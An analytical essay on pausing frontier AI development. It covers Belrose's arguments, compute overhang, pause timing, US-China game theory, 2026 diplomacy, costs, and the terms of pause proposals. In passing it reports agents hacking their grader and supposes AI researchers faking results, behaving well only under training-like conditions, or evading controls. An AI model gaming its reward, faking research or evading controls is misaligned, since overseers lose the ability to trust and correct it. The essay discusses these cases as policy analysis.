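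Anthropic tried a small version of this idea in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Other research continued. In Lifland's model, such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Six weeks of security work may still be worthwhile, but pausing one training run does very little to delay dangerous capabilities while thousands of engineers and AI agents keep improving everything else.

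Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, describes a stronger version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company would stop its frontier training runs, and possibly its small-scale capability research, and move the affected staff to alignment and product work. It would resume if others did not follow its example. This plan provides for the fourth premise because the company reassigns its researchers rather than relying on somebody to use the time.

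### Belrose's case against a pause

In 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. Almost all the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed on whether a pause would help. The AI researcher Nora Belrose, whose essay drew the most argument, opposed a pause largely because she accepted that a sudden jump in capability could leave people no chance to correct a mistake.

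Belrose's central argument was that a pause would cut off feedback that alignment research needs. Engineers almost never get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, see how it goes wrong and fix it. If development paused at GPT-4's level, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models that, in her view, developers could already align fairly well. Critics pointed out that jailbreaks still worked on GPT-4. Belrose replied that this was a failure of robustness rather than alignment, since even a well-meaning human assistant can be tricked.

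Belrose also pointed to the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since said that its efforts failed. Belrose thought the period also did harm by spreading misleading ideas, such as the expectation that AI systems would rigidly maximise a single goal. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions, in which plausible speculation becomes orthodoxy because nobody can test it.

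She then questioned whether anyone could stop capability research and keep alignment research going. Fine-tuning on human ratings had advanced both alignment and capability, as had methods in which models criticise and correct one another's answers. If most good alignment work also improves capability, a government that banned capability research would stifle alignment research too.

Belrose was also optimistic because engineers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She argued that training would therefore tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan would not help the network get better ratings.

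Last, she asked readers to judge the pause governments would probably adopt rather than the one advocates would design. She expected it to omit important countries, leave chip development unrestricted and contain loopholes. For example, companies could evade a limit on parameters by building smaller, more efficient models. She also expected it to drive some research underground or abroad, and thought the decision to end it would become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

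Steven Byrnes, Rafael Harth and others objected to her argument at the time, saying that good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, because a system with quite different goals might also behave well while people had power over it. Another participant noted that researchers could not distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that had learned to behave well only in conditions like those of its training. Daniel Filan defended the early theorists, arguing that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had anticipated something like the direction alignment research later took.

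Later evidence on the essay's claims is mixed. The agents that tried to hack their grader are a problem for the optimistic part. Hacking a grader can raise the score, so training does not automatically remove the habit and may strengthen it. Belrose could fairly reply that developers saw the behaviour and can now work on it, which is the feedback loop she wanted to protect.

The weakest part of the case against a pause is its appeal to the years before GPT-3. Those years are a poor comparison because there were few alignment researchers, and nobody had yet built the models they needed. A pause today would leave a much larger field with systems far stronger than GPT-4, which researchers could experiment on every day.

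Her claim that alignment and capability are inseparable is partly right. Researchers can improve the security of model weights and study how existing models work inside without building a new frontier model. Fine-tuning methods are harder to separate from capability, so a pause that allowed work on them would also allow some capability progress.

The point about feedback, that researchers learn more from better models, holds up best, though in 2026 it no longer clearly counts against a pause. Amodei accepts it for 2023 but reaches the opposite conclusion for the present, because researchers finally have models worth studying. But next year's models will be better still and will teach researchers more, so the principle alone is never a reason to stop. At some point the danger of building the next model will outweigh the value of what researchers would learn from it, and someone has to judge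 when.

### How a pause can store up a jump

Belrose's other main objection was compute overhang, the computing power that builds up unused during a pause and could allow a sudden jump when the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring this overhang by how far leading companies could quickly scale up their training runs if they wanted to and had permission.

Suppose companies would normally double the computation in their largest training run every year. Over five years they would build a series of models, each using twice the computation of the one before, and could examine each for signs of trouble. Now suppose a government stops large training runs for five years but lets factories keep making enough chips to support the same growth. Companies might use the new chips to serve customers during the pause. When it ended, they could switch those chips to training, and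 the next model could use 32 times the computation of the last, with no intermediate models to examine first.

Better chips add to the effect even if companies buy no more of them. Belrose assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. The same budget would then buy 16 times as much computation after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. Governments could spread out the jump by raising the limit in steps when the pause ended, but she doubted that they would do this in an orderly way.

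The largest estimates of overhang come from a debate over Plan A, a scenario recommended by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Kokotajlo work. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the plan. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to restrain software progress from about 2030, just before AI research would accelerate out of control, while both continue to build data centres. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

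Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, worked out what might happen if the deal collapsed. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's own designers estimate that every tenfold increase makes runaway AI research about five times as fast:

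- By 2033 there have been two tenfold increases, so the speed-up is 5 × 5 = 25.
- By 2040 there have been four, so it is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or roughly 600.

A transition that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. The 2040 figure is somewhat doubtful because it extrapolates one estimated ratio across a ten-thousandfold change, and because some research steps must happen in sequence however many chips are available. For example, an AI system cannot learn from an experiment until the experiment has finished. But even a transition of a month or two would leave people very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

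A government can largely prevent hardware overhang by also limiting chip production, since the overhang arises when chips accumulate while the work that would use them is paused. Forethought leans towards this alternative, in which countries would stop building chip factories and adding computing power, and let capability rise slowly through better software. They could add chips later if that proved safer, whereas under Plan A they would have to destroy very valuable data centres to change course. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that heavily limiting the supply of computing power could on its own gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

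Limiting chips has drawbacks too. Developers with plenty of chips can get more capability out of large models that reason in readable words, but a shortage gives them more reason to use compact systems that are harder to check because they reason in internal numbers nobody can read. Software is also harder to contain than data centres. And limiting chips doesn't stop unused algorithms from accumulating. Plan A would let companies research and publish algorithms that they may not yet use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt many of them at once.

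Another objection to pausing conflicts with the fear of overhang. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), wolajacy argues that recent progress has depended on a surge of investment, and that a pause would scare off investors and leave only slow improvements in chips to drive progress. If that is right, companies would not buy vast numbers of new chips during a pause, so the overhang would be much smaller. An opponent of a pause can worry that it would end the boom or that it would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities afterward, but each outcome makes the other less likely.

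### Pause now, or later?

Supporters of a later pause build on Belrose's point about capable models. During the 2023 debate, some favoured a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous, when alignment researchers would have the best systems to study. They could now add that those systems will be able to do much of the research. If governments have the political will for only one short pause, it makes sense to hold it when each month achieves the most. Some who favour waiting think it could plausibly make a pause ten times as useful.

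Plan A takes the idea furthest. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains that the two governments would raise a shared ceiling on capability until the mid-2030s and then stop at AIs about as able as the greatest human experts. These AIs would work on alignment for around ten years in guarded data centres, watched by people and other AIs. These precautions are needed because nobody would yet know whether the AIs doing the research were trustworthy, and an untrustworthy one might fake its results. The planners do not want to wait much longer than that, partly because agreements between rivals tend to break down and cheaper technology would make this one harder to enforce.

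Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause. Patel chose a line for the debate's subtitle that gives one reason to wait: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that began before the public saw the danger might not last until it was needed.

Waiting for the right moment to pause is risky because that moment could be brief and hard to recognise. An AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do capability research, and a company in a race has strong reasons to use it for the latter. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms now and resume only once they can protect their weights and research secrets. If they wait until AI is rapidly improving itself, and a rival steals their work, they may feel unable to stop even when they see their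 models going wrong.

Lifland reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. An early pause in AI research and development would allow time for negotiations and persuade China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes a speed limit on the feedback loop in which AI models help improve later ones. After building a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Lifland modelled this rule under the generous assumption that it took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work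 by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. These medians come from wide ranges, but they suggest that a waiting period is worth having, though the delay would be much too short if alignment needs years.

An early pause might also make a later one easier. It would set a precedent and teach officials how to define, inspect and end a halt. Researchers could also use the early pause to make the next AI systems more trustworthy and more useful for safety. That may take deliberate effort, because current training works best where a computer can check answers quickly, as in coding and mathematics. Good judgement about strategy, or about what people should want from AI, is much harder to score. Without that effort, companies could reach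 the later pause with AIs that are far better at building stronger AIs than at judging whether to build them.

But if a pause produced nothing useful, voters and politicians would be less willing to try another. A pause right after GPT-4 might well have discredited the idea in this way. That was a good argument against the 2023 demand, but it is weaker now that even Amodei, who opposes a pause, says researchers have plenty to work on.

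Pausing too early and pausing too late are also unequal mistakes. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace argues that the stakes of restricting AI too much are minuscule compared with those of restricting it too little, and that a society which stopped would probably start again before long. Critics who count the lives that faster medical progress might save would dispute "minuscule". Still, people can end an unnecessary pause but may not be able to undo the damage from one that comes too late.

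### A worked example

A small model shows which of these disagreements matter most. All the figures in it are illustrative and none is a forecast.

Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe without a pause and *T* the length of the pause in years. Suppose that research during the pause halves the risk every *H* years, and that overhang adds *A* percentage points for each year that chips accumulate. Then:

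Risk with a pause = *R* × ½^(*T*/*H*) + *A* × *T*

If the initial risk is 20 per cent, research halves it every five years, and overhang adds one percentage point a year, then a five-year pause lowers the risk to 15 per cent. Research cuts it to 10 per cent, and overhang adds 5 points. The table shows how the result changes when the pause still lasts five years but the other inputs differ.

| Illustrative case | Risk without a pause | Halving time | Overhang per year | Risk with a pause |
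|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 5 years | 1 point | 15% |
| Slow research | 20% | 20 years | 1 point | 22% |
| Slow research, chip production limited too | 20% | 20 years | 0 | 17% |
| Low initial risk | 5% | 5 years | 1 point | 7.5% |
| High initial risk, slow research | 50% | 20 years | 1 point | 47% |

If we vary the speed of research and keep the other starting figures the same, the pause helps only when researchers halve the risk in less than about twelve years. This is why Belrose's doubts about research during a pause are so important to her case. But if chip production also stops, even slow research leaves people safer than before.

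The initial risk can also reverse the answer. Someone who puts that risk at 5 per cent has little to gain from research during a pause and can lose more through overhang, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent should accept the pause even if research is slow. Forethought makes the same point about Plan A. If runaway AI research were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse, but overhang would do serious harm if the ordinary risk were 10 per cent and no runaway would otherwise happen.

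A longer pause is not always better. In the starting case, ten years of research would cut the risk to 5 per cent, but overhang would add 10 points, making the total 15 per cent, the same as after five years. The best length is about seven years, after which each extra year adds more risk than it removes. With no overhang, every extra year would reduce the risk, but by a smaller amount each time.

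The model can also compare pausing now with pausing later. If we ignore overhang and suppose that AI researchers would shorten the halving time from five years to two, a five-year pause now reduces the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, while a five-year pause later reduces it to about 3.5 per cent. But the later pause may never happen, because AI research could accelerate beyond control before anyone stops it, leaving the risk at 20 per cent. Waiting is better only if the chance of this is below about 39 per cent.

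Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a single year is close to that threshold, and Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent over three years is well below it. Neither was estimating the chance of missing a pause, but the comparison shows how two careful people could agree about almost everything else and still disagree about when to pause. They would also have to consider pausing twice. If an early pause brought the risk down to 10 per cent and left governments able to pause again, a second pause of five years, with risk falling at the faster rate, would take it below 2 per cent.

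## Judging whether rivals would comply and what a pause would cost

The calculations so far assume that everyone who could build dangerous AI stops at the same time. The most common objection to a pause is that if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that objection is right.

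### When racing is the best choice

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. We can give the outcomes illustrative scores from 0, for a country whose rival gets there first, to 100, for a country that gets there alone. If both pause, each keeps today's AI and neither dominates the other, so each scores 60. If both race, each spends heavily and ends up less secure, so each scores 30. The American score comes first in each cell.

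| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| US races | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 100 by racing and 60 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 30 by racing and nothing by pausing. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 30 each, when they could each have had 60 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

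Suppose also that if either country races, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone loses control of an AI system and both countries suffer a catastrophe, scored as −100. A country that races alone then expects 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, which is less than it gets from a mutual pause.

| With a 30 per cent shared risk | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 60, 60 | −30, 40 |
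| US races | 40, −30 | −9, −9 |

Each country now does best to pause if the other pauses, but it still does best to race if the other races, because racing then yields −9 and pausing yields −30. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare. Both countries prefer the mutual pause, and neither has a reason to break it as long as it can see the other complying.

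With these scores, pausing can be a country's best choice only if the risk is above 20 per cent. Even then, it should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, but the confidence it needs falls quickly as the risk rises. It must be at least 69 per cent sure at a risk of 25 per cent, 51 per cent sure at 30 per cent, and 20 per cent sure at 50 per cent. Strong evidence of danger can therefore make up for a lack of trust, and good ways of checking compliance can justify a pause when the danger is less certain.

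The example so far assumes that the two countries are equal. A country that is ahead might expect a payoff of 70 from a race in which both take part, and if it saw no danger, it would reject a mutual pause even if nobody could cheat. Given the shared danger, it would prefer the mutual pause once the risk passed about 6 per cent. Inspections matter most when the risk is between 6 and 20 per cent, because the leader would then want a deal but would also gain by secretly breaking it.

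Two sides in a prisoner's dilemma can also sustain restraint if they face the same choice repeatedly and each can respond when the other cheats. This works for tariffs, where a month of cheating gains little, but it works less well if a few months' lead could be decisive, as it might be once AI systems do most AI research.

A very high risk can make it sensible for a country to pause alone. Suppose the risk is 40 per cent if one country races and 60 per cent if two do. If China races, the United States then expects −40 by pausing and −48 by racing too. Few governments believe the risk is anywhere near this high, and leaders' choices in these games depend on what they believe about the danger and what they think their rivals believe, rather than on the true risk.

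Companies reason the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation but has indicated that he joined the race because he believes it would happen even without him. His reasoning fits the right-hand column of either table, where the rival is already racing.

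### How much time each kind of pause would gain

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce a pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

| Who pauses | Who catches up | Time gained |
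|---|---|---|
| One company | Its nearest competitor | Probably weeks or a few months |
| The United States | The nearest Chinese company | About six months |
| The United States and China | The next closest developer anywhere | A couple of years |
| Every country | Nobody, unless someone cheats | As long as the agreement holds, potentially decades |

The estimate for the United States dates from November 2025. A year later, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, so six months remains a reasonable figure for publicly available models. The true gap may be somewhat longer, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

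A gap in months is an imperfect guide to what a pause would gain, though. Chinese companies might slow down if they had no new American models to learn from, or speed up if American researchers and investors moved to China. And if AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, as Amodei says, a six-month lead now represents more progress than it did in 2025, so the United States would give up more by letting China catch up.

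The United States is trying to widen its lead over China by restricting Chinese access to advanced AI chips. In November 2026 it moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to them, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). This might let the United States pause alone for longer, since a rival with fewer chips takes longer to catch up. It also makes a joint pause harder to negotiate, because Chinese officials may see any American proposal to limit computing as another attempt to hold their country back. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators had already attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

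Six months is too short for most of the research that advocates hope a pause would allow, but it could be enough to secure model weights or open negotiations. A country that paused for a fixed period could also resume before it lost its lead. The case for a longer American pause depends on China joining, and for a pause of many years, nearly every other country would have to join too.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

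Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. After their May meeting in Beijing, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments would hold talks on AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, described the summit as almost unfruitful on science and technology.

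Trump and Xi have both rebuffed recent calls from inside the American technology industry to slow AI development, Al Jazeera reported in *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). In September, the same week Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" from then on.

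The visit produced two agreements on AI. The governments would hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to report.

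The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese State Council's statement, which ChinaTechNews.com quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called them an AI dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, though readers could easily take the American name to mean that the two countries are discussing AI that far exceeds human ability. Anyone who proposes a treaty banning superintelligence will now have to explain to American officials that it would not ban chatbots.

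Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides in the dialogue expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

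Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump told the other leaders there that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*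 (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these agreements limits what a company may train. Xi's words are closer to the advocates' position than Trump's, but Xi has not proposed a pause either. At the same summit he called AI and the digital economy engines of growth and urged wider adoption. Those aims are compatible with a halt that leaves existing AI in use. But the country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down, so talk of human control is weak evidence of how much danger Xi sees. If China opened a large data centre to foreign inspectors or delayed a powerful model for safety reasons, that would be much stronger evidence, because China would have to give something up.

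Trump's public position fits the first table better than the second. A leader who thinks AI is almost completely good and expects to win has little reason to accept even a perfectly verified deal. Trump may be bargaining, and a serious accident could change his mind.

The modest agreements of 2026 could still help. In a stag hunt, either side may start racing because it misreads the other, and a working channel would let a government explain an accident before its rival took it for an attack or a breach. Shared testing could matter more. If American and Chinese officials saw the same model evade its controls, both would have the same evidence of the danger, and each would know the other had seen it. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable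 (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The same article reported that the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

### Money and jobs

Even if rivals would comply, a pause is justified only if its benefits outweigh its harms. Scher and colleagues expect their own proposal to forgo useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They still support it because they think racing to superintelligence is worse.

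Existing models would stay on sale under their plan, and businesses and hospitals could keep finding new uses for them for years. Only the gains that need more capable models would have to wait, but these could be large. If such models would add one percentage point to annual growth, a five-year pause would leave the world economy about 5 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, a gap bigger than Germany's annual output.

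Investors would lose money first. The share prices of AI companies and chipmakers partly reflect profits that investors expect from models not yet built. If a pause delayed those profits for many years, prices would fall at once, and pension savers as well as billionaires would lose money. The losses would be smaller because companies would save the cost of their next training runs and could still sell their existing products. Governments could reduce the losses further by announcing in advance what would trigger a pause and what would end it. But investors who paid prices that only superintelligence could justify would lose money under any effective pause, and they have good lobbyists to oppose one.

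The effect on workers is harder to predict. People who build data centres or make chips could lose their jobs quickly, while workers whom better AI would have replaced would keep their jobs for longer. Scher and colleagues count preventing mass unemployment as a side benefit of a halt. That benefit would last only as long as the halt, unless governments used the time to prepare.

### Surveillance, entrenchment and secret projects

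A government can't enforce a limit on computing without knowing who has the chips. Under the institute's draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and large laboratories but not ordinary computer owners. To find unregistered chips, governments would rely on supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections.

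The limit might not stay at 16 chips, though. If researchers kept doubling the efficiency of algorithms every year, a single chip could do the work of 16 after four years, and a government would have to watch every chip to prevent the same training runs. The institute would therefore restrict some research on algorithms as well. That would slow the spread of surveillance to smaller computers, but the state would have to monitor what scientists write and discuss, which many people find more alarming. Courts, published rules and an expiry date would give researchers some protection in a democracy, but much less in China.

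Advocates reply that forgoing a pause also threatens liberty, because whoever controlled a superintelligence could watch and manipulate people far more effectively than any chip inspector. This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but others will see a guaranteed loss of privacy in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

A pause could also entrench whoever is ahead when it begins. Newcomers could not overtake OpenAI or Anthropic by training a better model, and the established companies could spend the pause signing up customers. Poorer countries might object that the United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, had advanced first and then stopped others from catching up, especially since those two would be the first members of the council governing the institute's proposed agreement.

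But a ceiling on capability also lets others catch up with the leaders, which is why Scher and colleagues say the United States would lose its lead under their plan. A pause would therefore tend to protect the leading group as a whole while narrowing the differences within it. Competition authorities could limit some of the group's commercial advantage. The coalition could compensate other countries for the rest by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which the institute suggests as a way to get them to join.

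The last political cost is that development could move to less careful people. A secret military project would have no outside testers and no customers to complain when something went wrong, and its staff might be afraid to report an accident. If the careful developers obeyed a pause and only the careless ones cheated, the pause could reduce the total amount of dangerous AI and still lower the world's chance of surviving it.

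Secrecy would also slow such a project, because a hidden team would struggle to gather enough chips and would lose the help of most of the world's researchers. How reliably inspectors could find one depends on how an international halt is verified. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could persuade nearly every other country to join, use sanctions on those that refused, and suppress whatever dangerous development remained. Suppression might work against a small country, but it could start a war with a determined holdout that has nuclear weapons. Anyone who favours enforcement on that scale should weigh that risk against the benefits of a pause.

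### Lives lost to delay

A pause could do the most harm to health, because superintelligence might cure diseases that now kill almost everyone. In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated, since everyone now alive will die of something without it.

In one of his simpler calculations, Bostrom finds that people who wanted only to maximise their expected years of life should accept a 97 per cent risk of immediate death from superintelligence. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as people in their early twenties. At that age group's death rate, they would live for about 1,400 years on average, so even a 3 per cent chance of success would give them 42 expected years, slightly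 more than they have now.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Pausing means building it later, and Bostrom's fuller models allow safety to improve with time. In many of them, the best plan is to move quickly to very capable AI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This supports pausing later rather than now, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

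About 60 million people die each year, or around 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a pause would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by roughly 0.75 percentage points for each year of delay to be worthwhile for people alive today, or nearly 4 points over five years. In the starting case of the earlier worked example, a five-year pause reduced the risk by 5 points, so it would be worthwhile, but only narrowly. When research was slow and governments also limited chip production, the risk fell by about 3 points, so the pause's benefits and harms would roughly balance.

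These figures favour the case against delay, because superintelligence would not end all deaths immediately. Treatments would still need testing and manufacture, and some people would still die in accidents and wars. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, the reduction in risk needed to justify each year of delay would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. Work on specialised medical AI could also continue during a pause if the rules allowed it, and would save some of the same lives.

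Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. If future generations also matter, extinction would be a vastly greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, and even a very small reduction in risk could justify years of delay. The case for delay also depends on age. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying in the coming year, so one who cares only about their own survival has good reason to want superintelligence soon. A ten-year-old, whose chance is nearer one in ten thousand, can wait longer.

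## Choosing what to restrict, when to start and when to stop

A pause's drawbacks and safety benefits depend on its terms. Anyone drafting one has to decide what to restrict, who must comply, what triggers the restriction, how long it lasts and what ends it. Governments could restrict the training of new models, the release of finished ones, research on better algorithms, or the supply of chips.

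The best-known proposals differ widely on what to restrict, when to start and when to stop. PauseAI (2024) published a plan for a worldwide pause and has since revised it. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on general models as capable as GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement concerns only superintelligence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes slowing progress without halting it.

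| Proposal | What it restricts | Who is bound | What starts it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training general models above set limits; releasing models with dangerous capabilities | All UN members | A treaty, though countries may act sooner | Indefinitely | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
| Stop AI | Training and using general models at or above GPT-4's level | Everyone | A new law | For ever | Nothing |
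| Future of Life Institute | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | A prohibition | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Development above a compute threshold | Countries that sign, and their developers | Safety institutes find the risk unacceptable | While the risk stays unacceptable | Presumably a finding that the risk is acceptable |
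| Amodei | The speed at which companies improve their models | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | Already begun at Anthropic | No general halt | For each model, enough time to make it safe, with outside confirmation |

The drafters are much more exact about what to restrict than about when to stop restricting it.

### How PauseAI's text has changed

The October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal called for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It classed a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if the model had more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

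Smaller models would still need the agency's approval above a certain size. PauseAI suggested a billion parameters, which is fewer than the largest version of GPT-2 had in 2019. Read literally, that threshold would require many student projects to get approval.

PauseAI (2025), in a version dated February, changed the limit on ability from a comparison with GPT-4 to an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86 per cent, so the limit hardly changed, but an inspector can check an exam score more easily than a claim to be "beyond GPT-4". The score is still a poor measure of danger because MMLU tests knowledge, and a model can answer questions about law and chemistry without being able to hack computer systems. A developer would also have to predict the score before training began.

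The same revision added a demand for a faster way to make treaties. PauseAI noted that three international safety summits had produced nothing legally binding, and it wanted a process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. Removing the veto would help less than it seems to, because any country could still refuse to sign.

By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had named the agency the AI Safety Agency and added a safeguard. A sufficiently large coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it was safe, and could object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. Earlier versions had demanded democratic control without providing a way to exercise it. The effect of the veto depends heavily on how large the coalition must be. If each country had one vote and a third of them could block a system, the smallest third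 could do so while representing about 1 per cent of the world's population.

PauseAI's public demand is far simpler. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, describe it as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, ultimately secured by a binding treaty. They argue that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They are probably right, but legislators would still have to vote on the details of a pause.

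### Where to set a compute limit

Most drafters of international agreements would regulate training above a certain number of FLOP. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the dimensions of a Llama 3 model that Meta released in 2024. The rule of thumb gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is legal under PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵, which would let the company use up to about 24 trillion tokens, but illegal under a limit of 10²⁴.

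The difference between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ is small compared with the range of proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed the lowest limit and was one of the first attempts to write treaty text for a moratorium. The last column below shows how long 1,000 H100s would take to reach each limit at 40 per cent of their maximum speed.

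| Training FLOP | Where the figure comes from | Effect above it | Time for 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Moratorium | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ | A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | Robert Trager and colleagues | Regulation under an international agreement | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | No training unless safety can be guaranteed | 9½ months |
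| 10²⁶ | President Biden's executive order of 2023 | Developers must report to the government | 8 years |

The European Union also uses 10²⁵, but only to decide which models carry extra legal duties.

A low limit leaves a wide margin of safety but is very hard to police. A single H100 could reach Miotti and Wasil's cap in a month, and training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 300 times as much computation as the cap allows. Enforcing it would mean monitoring almost everyone who owns a powerful AI chip. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, but the limit would permit models that may already be dangerous.

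### What a FLOP count leaves out

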